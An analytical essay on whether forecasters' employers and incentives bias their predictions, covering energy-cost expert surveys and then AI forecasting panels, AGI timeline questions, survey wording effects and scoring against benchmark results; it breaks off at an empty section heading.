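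If industry experts wanted to make nuclear power look attractive, they would have been expected to predict lower costs. They may have given high estimates because they knew more about the difficulties of building a plant. But high estimates could also serve the industry by making a case for public money to bring costs down. The survey cannot determine whether the industry's interest favored high or low estimates.

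Nobody can score these forecasts until 2030, but the early evidence favors the pessimists. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started operating in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice the original estimate of about 14 billion dollars. But one project is not a fair sample of the designs in the surveys, some of which nobody has built commercially.

For solar power, by contrast, Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2015) found that experts' employers had no effect on their central estimates of costs in 2030. Their paper, *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions on experts' estimates of the future costs of photovoltaics*, combined five surveys covering 65 experts in total. It did find that experts who answered in person were more optimistic than those who answered online. With only 65 people divided among three kinds of employer, the study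 could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with their costs in 2019. Both the experts and the statistical models had underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. This was the experts' larger mistake, and because they shared it, comparing experts from different employers would not have revealed it.

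Wind specialists were too pessimistic as well. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) reported the views of 163 experts. Their median forecast was that costs would fall by 24 to 30 percent by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. Costs then fell much faster than that. When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020, the experts expected 2050 costs to be about half what the first survey had predicted.

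The first survey also identified a small group of leading experts in advance. These prominent insiders expected larger cost reductions than the other respondents did, and their forecasts were closer to the truth. They may have understood the technology better, or they may have been lucky that the surprise was in the direction they favored. A single rapid fall in costs, like the yen's single long rise, is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

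Insiders have also been more optimistic in Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight* (Tichy, 2004) examined an Austrian study of future technologies. Participants who rated their own expertise on a question highest were more optimistic than those who rated theirs lower. Tichy attributed this to their involvement in the field and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it.

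An expert with a high self-rating may have no financial stake, and people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to specialize in it. The experts with higher self-ratings may also have been right. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) examined the motive more directly in *Desirability bias in foresight*. They found that Delphi participants tended to give higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable. That fits motivated belief, but people may also come to like a future they already think is likely.

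Older technology forecasts can be checked against what happened. Wise (1976) did this in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* for 1,556 public predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was unrelated to it. However, these forecasters chose their own subjects, so an expert who made a bold prediction about a difficult problem may have scored no better than an outsider who made an easy one.

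## How AI developers' forecasts compare with those of other experts

The energy surveys could compare experts by employer because they asked everyone the same questions, and there is now a similar survey for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and surveys about once a month. In the first three surveys, people who work in the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. That is surprising if developers are generally optimistic about their own technology. But only 20 members of the panel worked for the five leading AI companies, so the surveys could have missed a sizeable difference.

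### Who answers

In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the three surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

| Group | Experts | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, mostly at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
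| AI policy | 119 | Staff of think tanks and research institutes |

Another 21 of the industry members work for other leading or well-funded AI companies, or have contributed to a leading language model. The remaining 35 joined the group in other ways, such as through a colleague's recommendation. The organisers sort people by their present employer, so a computer scientist who has moved from a university to a lab counts as industry.

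Of the 1,640 industry people on the organisers' list, 57 (3.5 percent) completed a survey, compared with between 8 and 11 percent in the other three groups. Staff of the ten labs that had trained the largest models made up 18 percent of the people first invited but only 8 percent of those who answered.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for low participation by lab employees by giving more weight to the answers of those who took part, which hardly changed the panel's overall forecasts. This weighting does not correct for any difference in views between the employees who answered and those who stayed away. Such a difference could arise if the people closest to unreleased models are the busiest or the least free to talk.

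### Thirty-two differences out of 408

Murphy and colleagues compared four kinds of expert on 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster progress. The four groups form six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. The two groups differed significantly at the 5 percent level in 32 of these, or 7.8 percent. The researchers call this similar to what chance would produce.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about one time in a hundred, but they are far from independent because the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions. Experts often gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each of several years, so a group that happened to include a few enthusiasts for self-driving cars could produce several significant results. The total is therefore weak evidence that any of the groups differ, and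 only half of the comparisons involve the industry group.

The same method did find differences in other comparisons. Experts expected faster progress than the public in 71 percent of the forecasts and slower progress in 21 percent. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts in 26 percent and faster progress in 4 percent, with no significant difference in the rest. Some of these gaps were large. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8 percent. But superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drugs discovered with AI, expecting them to bring in 45 percent of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25 percent.

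### What the panel could have missed

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have found one. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. If two groups' answers are equally spread out, the smallest gap that meets this standard at the 5 percent significance level is about

gap = 2.81 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and the gap is in standard deviations of the experts' answers.

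For example, the panel forecast the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one when the survey took place. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 30 to 81 percent. A bell curve with that spread has a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points.

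| Comparison | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection | In points on the Millennium question |
|---|---|---|
| 20 employees of the five companies, 319 other experts | 0.65 | 25 |
| 76 industry members, 263 other experts | 0.37 | 14 |
| 76 industry members, 76 computer scientists | 0.46 | 17 |
| 57 industry members, 220 other experts | 0.42 | 16 |

The last row is there because not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which included the Millennium question, had 277 experts, 57 of them from industry.

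If employees of the five companies answered 15 points higher than everyone else on average, a test on this one question would miss the difference about 60 percent of the time. The true miss rate is probably higher, because colleagues tend to share an outlook. If the 20 employees were spread evenly over the five companies, and the correlation between colleagues' answers were 0.2, they would provide only as much information as about 12 or 13 independent people. The smallest detectable gap would then rise from 0.65 to 0.81 standard deviations.

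Comparing the whole industry group with the others does not solve the problem. If the 20 employees of the five companies leaned one standard deviation toward fast progress and the other 56 industry members did not lean at all, the industry average would move by only 20/76, or 0.26, of a standard deviation. That is too small a shift to detect reliably with this panel.

The average difference between experts and the public is about 0.29 standard deviations. If industry members differed that much from each of the other three groups on every question, about 70 to 90 of the 204 comparisons involving them should have been significant. Only 32 of all 408 comparisons were. This is fairly good evidence against an industry lean as large and as general as the difference between experts and the public. The comparisons could easily have missed a lean on a few questions, or one confined to frontier labs.

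A better test would use fewer comparisons. An analyst could put each expert's answers to the 14 questions on a common scale, average them, and compare the groups once. If one person's answers to different questions have a correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable gap falls to 0.38 standard deviations for the 20 employees and 0.22 for the industry group. Detecting much smaller gaps would require more people.

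### Economists and AI specialists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the results group the industry and policy professionals together as "AI experts". This table shows the median forecasts for the United States. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

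| | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of income in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |

The AI experts and the economists agreed about growth in the next few years and differed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy by the middle of the century. The AI experts expected larger effects, including unwelcome ones. In the rapid scenario, they forecast a median household income of $95,000, compared with the economists' $100,000. Hope for good news about AI would not alone explain why they expected more growth but lower household income. An AI company might still gain from both forecasts, because both make its product look powerful.

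Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. When they asked about the chance of slow progress, the middle half of answers ran from about 17 to 60 percent for both economists and AI experts. But comparing 27 industry professionals with 69 economists is about as imprecise as LEAP's comparison of 20 employees with everyone else. And if industry and policy professionals in the same group lean in opposite directions, those differences would cancel out.

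### Lab leaders and the median expert

The heads of AI companies have forecast much faster progress than the LEAP panel has. Murphy and colleagues collected some of these leaders' public statements from late 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI thought it practically certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a more cautious estimate of five to ten years, possibly toward the lower end.

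The panel's questions do not match these statements exactly, but its forecasts clearly differ from them. Amodei said that AI might raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median expert expected the number of American white-collar jobs to grow by 2 percent by the end of 2030, less than the 6.8 percent that the recent trend implied. On average, experts expected 23 percent of the panel to describe progress by the end of 2030 as rapid.

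These four people differ from the panel in more than where they work. They speak in public, to investors, regulators and possible recruits. Few people would found or run an AI company without unusual faith in the technology. Murphy and colleagues also chose statements bold enough to be worth comparing. So the contrast does not show that ordinary lab employees expect such fast progress, and 20 employees are too few to tell whether they do.

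The leaders' statements can also influence the experts they are compared with. In January 2025, Hassabis said his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Experts who gave high forecasts on the Millennium question often cited his statement as evidence, while those who gave low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it. If a leader exaggerates and half of the outsiders believe the claim, the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts shrinks, and both groups predict faster progress than is likely.

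### How wording can hide a gap or create one

The 23 percent comes from an unusual question, in which LEAP described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI capabilities in 2030 and asked what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of that year, choose each one as the best match. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom everybody expects to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of victory. The institute changed the wording of its report in December 2025.

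The difference matters for comparing groups. Suppose an engineer sees a 40 percent chance of rapid progress and a professor sees a 10 percent chance. Both think that 70 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 10 percent will choose it even if it doesn't. The shares they should expect on average are

engineer: 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 10 = 34 percent

professor: 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 10 = 16 percent

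Their beliefs differ by 30 points, but their answers differ by 18. If the engineer also expects the panel to be slow to recognise rapid progress, and puts the two shares at 40 and 5 percent, her answer falls to 19 percent and the gap almost disappears.

People may also just name the share they think most likely. The engineer and the professor would then both answer 10 percent, because both think rapid progress probably won't happen. Two other people who put the chance of rapid progress at 45 and 55 percent would answer 10 and 70 percent, although they hardly disagree.

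A member of the LEAP team defended the question in a reply to the post. Nobody can measure objectively whether progress has been "rapid", so asking forecasters to predict the panel's later verdict lets the organisers score the answers and pay people for accuracy. This helps if a group might otherwise slant its answers. However, each answer then combines a forecast about AI with a forecast of other experts' judgement.

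The critic originally objected to the scenarios themselves, because even in the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects progress to stop has no better option than "slow", and the three choices may suggest that each deserves a fair share of the votes. The LEAP team member replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If people move their answers halfway toward a third for each option, forecasts of 10 and 40 percent become 22 and 37 percent, which halves the gap between them.

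Karger and colleagues used nearly the same scenarios but asked for the probability of each. The middle half of their AI experts gave the rapid scenario between 5 and 20 percent, while the middle half of LEAP's experts answered between 10 and 30 percent. The wording may explain part of the difference, although the two surveys also had different respondents and took place at different times.

Questions about when AGI will arrive have similar problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of agreement by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Including the possibility that agreement never comes this century moves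 the 50 percent date to around 2057. Two groups could therefore both answer 2050 and still disagree widely, if one put the chance of AGI this century at 95 percent and the other at 60.

The same post defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote defines it as surpassing top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which sounds harder.

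Small changes of this kind can shift dates by decades. The critic cites a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, in which the median date moved by 69 years when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". The LEAP team member pointed out that the two terms need not mean the same thing. A lab employee thinking of the automation of tasks and an academic thinking of the automation of occupations could report dates decades apart without disagreeing about the technology.

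Experts can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. On the Millennium question, those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI as substantial, while those with low forecasts tended to require a contribution that people could not have made without it. Some also assumed that the official prize had to be awarded, which takes at least two years after publication. An analyst could check how much such differences matter by randomly giving half of each group one wording and half another. If developers give higher forecasts than academics under both wordings, the gap probably reflects different expectations.

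### What researchers say about each other

Interviews can show how people interpret a question and why they disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

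Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were divided, and several thought automation would take a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, and pointed out that even experts can rarely recognise such ideas in advance. One of the professors, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

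These interviews come closer than LEAP to comparing frontier labs with outsiders, but the sample is tiny. Even if all seven lab researchers had seen a clear path, the difference would be statistically significant only if no more than four of the nine academics did. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and six out of seven did not take part. They found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, although they asked for people who might disagree. One author developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the transcripts into them for the group comparisons. The interviews are more useful for the explanations people gave than for measuring the gap between groups.

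One of those explanations was first-hand experience. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had heard the objections to fast progress two and four years earlier and had seen them proved wrong. They may have gained real knowledge from this, or they may be extrapolating from a few good years, like the grain traders who did well as long as prices kept rising.

Lab researchers may also come to have better evidence than outsiders if labs keep models capable of AI research for their own use. Outsiders would then find it harder to check the researchers' claims. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

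Researchers at the labs also said that strong believers often leave universities to join them. More sceptical participants said that labs depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what they can do. Every participant at a lab reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, often encouraged by managers. Colleagues who regularly discuss the same arguments will tend to reach similar forecasts, whatever their reasons for joining.

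### Do optimists choose the field?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI experts will expect human-level AI earlier than randomly chosen people would after learning everything the experts know. How soon someone expects it depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as temperament and views about the history of technology. People who are optimistic for those other reasons are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic are more likely to specialise in AGI.

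A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people's first guesses about the date of AGI follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, centered on the true date, and that the 10% with the earliest guesses become AI researchers. The researchers start out 17.5 years too early on average, and everyone else two years too late. If both groups then see the same evidence, and it halves each person's error, the researchers are still almost nine years too early on average, while the others are only one year too late.

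The example assumes that the first guesses are right on average. If most people begin with a date 15 years too late, the future researchers start out only 2.5 years too early, and the others 17 years too late. The selection is just as strong as before, but the future researchers are now closer to the truth than the others.

AI Impacts examined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of public predictions. The institute works on AI safety. The median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and AI researchers were more optimistic than people outside the field. But the predictions made since 2000 include only 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from others. They also long predate today's systems, so they are of historical interest.

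AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could explain these gaps as well as selection could, and treated the gaps as a likely upper limit on the selection bias. It also argued that most of the bias should be in the smaller, selected group, as in the first version of the example, but that follows only if people outside the field are roughly right.

In the more recent LEAP survey, from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy about world events, mostly not about AI. If enthusiasm had drawn experts into AI and made their forecasts decades too early, superforecasters should expect AGI much later than the experts do. But superforecasters read what experts write, so their view is not fully independent. The expert figure also includes economists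 and policy researchers, so it is weak evidence on whether the most optimistic engineers go to frontier labs.

Who chooses to answer a survey can also affect its results. A survey by AI Impacts published in 2018, like most surveys before LEAP, sampled researchers who had published at machine learning conferences. Murphy and colleagues report that those who responded had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than the invited group as a whole, and that such researchers tended to expect human-level AI earlier. The survey's median forecast may therefore have been earlier than the whole field's, even if every answer was sincere.

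### What each side gains

Lab employees share their company's interest in attracting investors, and many own shares or options in it. A senior engineer's forecast of slow progress could be awkward at a company that is raising money by predicting fast progress, but it would hardly be awkward in an anonymous survey.

Academics have incentives too, and according to the interviews these mostly favor late dates. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics are expected to criticize, and that those who don't seem uninformed. A doctoral student said that people could be ridiculed as crackpots for raising the idea of an intelligence explosion. One lab researcher thought academics were afraid of losing funding if they discussed it. Academics' incentives could therefore explain part of any gap between their forecasts and those of lab researchers.

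LEAP's policy group includes people from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI and can gain attention and donations from forecasts that it will arrive soon. The group also includes people from AI Now, which is more concerned with the power of technology companies today and gains less from such forecasts. A single average for the group hides any difference between their forecasts.

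Twenty-eight percent of LEAP's experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Many people in this movement worry about advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety. Giving these respondents less weight hardly changed the overall results.

These incentives make LEAP's null result harder to interpret. If industry members lean toward early dates because of their investors and policy researchers do so because of their donors, the two groups will agree and both will be wrong. Superforecasters have less at stake in either direction, so comparing specialists with them is a better way to find interest-linked optimism than comparing two groups of specialists. To do this for frontier labs, the organisers would need far more than 20 lab employees. With 60 superforecasters and 100 lab employees, they would have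 an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.46 standard deviations on one question.

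## What can be tested before the forecast event happens

Before AGI arrives, analysts can learn something from how people revise their forecasts and from shorter-term questions that already have answers. They can also look for situations in which a person's interests change while their knowledge stays the same. Recruiting more lab employees would measure the gap between them and superforecasters more precisely, but neither that nor asking the same people every month would show whose date for AGI is closer to the truth.

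### Ten surveys about one date

Suppose lab employees expect AGI eight years earlier than superforecasters do, and the gap is about the same in ten monthly surveys. Like the six surveys about one wheat harvest, these ten are not independent. An unreleased model the employees saw before the first survey, or a long-held expectation of rapid progress, would affect their answers in all ten.

To see how little the repetition adds, imagine surveys about many technologies, ten for each. Part of the variation in the gap is between technologies, and the rest is between one survey and the next on the same technology. If ρ is the share between technologies, n surveys about a single technology are worth

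n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.9, ten surveys are worth 1.1, and so are a hundred. The overlapping yen forecasts were less of a problem, because two forecasts made more than six months apart had no surprises in common. Ten surveys do at least show that the gap was not a slip in one of them.

The arrival of AGI will also be only one outcome. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. A reader might think that one of these figures is correct and that each is equally likely to be. If Bostrom affirms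 that AGI exists, that reader should become 90 percent confident in the experts' figure. If he does not, the reader should become only 52 percent confident in the superforecasters' figure, because both groups expected a "no", the superforecasters with 99 percent confidence and the experts with 91.

### When the date keeps receding

A forecast that always puts AGI ten years away can be correct every time, even though it looks like wishful thinking. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The expected wait is then 1/0.1, or ten years. If a year passes without AGI, the expected wait is still ten years, so an accurate forecaster will move the expected date one year later.

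The forecast date can even move back by more than one year per year when the forecaster reasons correctly. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of AGI is either 10 percent or 2 percent, and that both are equally likely. These chances imply average waits of 10 and 50 years, so the expected wait is 30 years. After ten years without AGI, the lower chance has become more plausible, and the expected wait has risen to 38 years. The forecast date is then 18 years later than it was at the start.

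Probabilities for a fixed deadline give a better test. The table shows the correct forecasts when the yearly chance is 10 percent.

| Start of year, no AGI yet | Expected arrival | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2036 | 41% |
| 2027 | 2037 | 34% |
| 2028 | 2038 | 27% |
| 2029 | 2039 | 19% |
| 2030 | 2040 | 10% |

At the start of 2026 the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and a year later it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. The forecast falls by 6.6 points if the first year passes without AGI, which has a 90 percent chance of happening, and rises by 59 points if AGI arrives. On average the revision is

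0.9 × (−6.6) + 0.1 × 59 = 0

As long as AGI has not arrived, an analyst sees only the falls. It would be a mistake to call the early forecasts too high for that reason. The right comparison is with the fall that the forecaster's own figures imply. If p is the chance given for the deadline and h is the chance given for the coming year, then after a year with no arrival and no other news the forecast should be

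(p − h) / (1 − h)

With p at 41 percent and h at 10, this gives 34 percent. The difference between the new forecast and this benchmark is the part of the revision that news has to explain, and it should average zero over many independent pieces of news. A group that still forecasts 41 percent after a year needs good news to justify it. If lab employees' forecasts fall below the benchmark year after year and superforecasters' do not, the employees' downward revisions were predictable, which means their earlier forecasts were too high. To use this test, a survey has to ask about the coming year as well as the deadline.

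The size of the revisions can also be tested. If nobody can predict a forecaster's revisions, the squared revisions should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), the uncertainty in an initial forecast of p. For someone who starts at 40 percent, the limit is 0.24. If they move to 50 percent and then alternate between 30 and 50, their total over ten surveys is 0.33. One person can exceed the limit by chance, but a group that exceeds it on average is adding noise or overreacting to news.

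Neither test can detect a constant bias. If the true yearly chance of AGI is 2 percent and a group always says 10 percent, all its revisions will still match the benchmark. The only evidence against the group is that AGI doesn't arrive, and that evidence accumulates slowly. Even if the yearly chance were 10 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of no AGI after 28 years.

Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how they would revise their forecasts if they learned a particular result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR asked them for the probability that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029, with and without the assumption that AI systems had beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from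 8 to 18 percent, and the experts' median rose from 20 to 20.5 percent.

Such answers commit people to a later forecast. For example, a superforecaster might give 8 percent now, say they would give 18 percent after such a result, and see a 30 percent chance of getting one. If the result doesn't come, they must lower their forecast to 3.7 percent to be consistent. Researchers can check in a few years whether each person's forecast changed as their earlier answers implied. They have to check individuals, because medians of different people's answers don't have to be consistent in this way.

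### Panels that asked the same people again

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back in 2019 to the 352 machine learning researchers who had answered a survey three years earlier, and could match the answers of 49. In the first survey, these 49 as a group gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. In the second, that date moved to 2076. If the yearly chance were constant, the 3.35 years between the surveys would alone have moved the date to 2065. The other 11 years could be due to news or changed minds, but the whole shift was not statistically significant, so they could also be due to luck.

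The researchers matched only people who had answered the same version of the question both times. In a larger sample from 2019, people who named the year for a given probability expected waits 57 percent shorter than people who gave the probability for a given year. If a panel switched versions between surveys, its forecasts could therefore shift by decades without anybody changing their mind.

Surveys that draw a new sample each time are even harder to interpret. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. A shift that large can be rational if the year's news was surprising enough. But part of it may be due to changes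 in who answered, and no matter how many people revised their forecasts, most were reacting to the same news.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey, nine months earlier, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The question used a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The figures are the average expected levels among people who answered both times.

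| | First survey | Eighth survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. We would expect this if the experts knew something in 2025 that became public later. But the superforecasters may also have changed their forecasts because they had seen the experts' first answers, in which case the smaller gap would not be evidence of who was right.

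Individual answers moved much more than the averages. About 15 percent of participants went up by more than one level, and 11 percent went down by more than one. Two surveys are not enough to tell whether these people changed their minds or answered carelessly in one of them. A third would help, because careless answers tend to return to where they started. The institute compared experts with superforecasters and the public but gave no separate figures for lab employees. The question was also about AI's impact, so the surveys do not yet test how people revise an arrival date.

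### AI questions that already have answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
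| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the AI questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, as an interested group would, but they still underestimated it. The experts were also more optimistic about green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the outcome was 0.01. Anyone who concluded from the AI questions that experts are more optimistic because they know more, and so moved the hydrogen forecast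 toward theirs, would have made it less accurate.

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. The four AI outcomes should count as weaker evidence than four independent outcomes, because most of them resulted from the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models.

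The Olympiad result has another weakness. The question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so in 2025 it could have an answer only if the medal came early. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) calls this problem *surprisingly-early bias*. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 50 percent chance of happening within ten years, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the decade. After two years, ten events have happened and the other 90 questions are still open. An analyst who scores only the closed questions finds that all ten events happened and concludes that the forecasters were far too cautious.

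The paper uses 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 of the events were scheduled to close after the researchers collected the data, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters seemed. To avoid this problem, an analyst can wait for each question's scheduled date, or compare the number of events that have happened so far with the number people expected by now.

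Two of LEAP's most striking results have this weakness. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2026 was plainly too low. But a comment under the post points out that the benchmark had only 15 hard problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems.

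The other result concerns METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In the spring of 2026, AI could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Evidence of fast progress like this appears early, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until December.

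Forecasts that close on the same date show less of a pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
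| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These respondents expected advanced AI unusually early, but they were not too optimistic about the coming year. Their largest error was predicting half the revenue that the companies achieved. The survey had given them an outdated baseline for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one they would have predicted at most about $19 billion. They were also overconfident about revenue, since only 58 percent of the optional 80 percent confidence intervals they gave contained the actual figure.

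A group with even earlier dates did overestimate the pace of progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divided the actual pace of progress on each measure by the predicted pace, and concluded that the world was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent against a predicted 85.

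The researchers graded their own forecast, and the result depended on their method. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and taking the median would have given 84. They chose a method that gave a lower figure because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important. That choice made their forecast look worse, so it's hard to suspect them of grading themselves generously. They also report that their expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025.

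The published results of these surveys compare experts with superforecasters, or people who predicted early dates with those who predicted late ones. None separates lab employees from academics, so they don't show whether lab employees were more or less accurate than others.

### Lab leaders' deadlines

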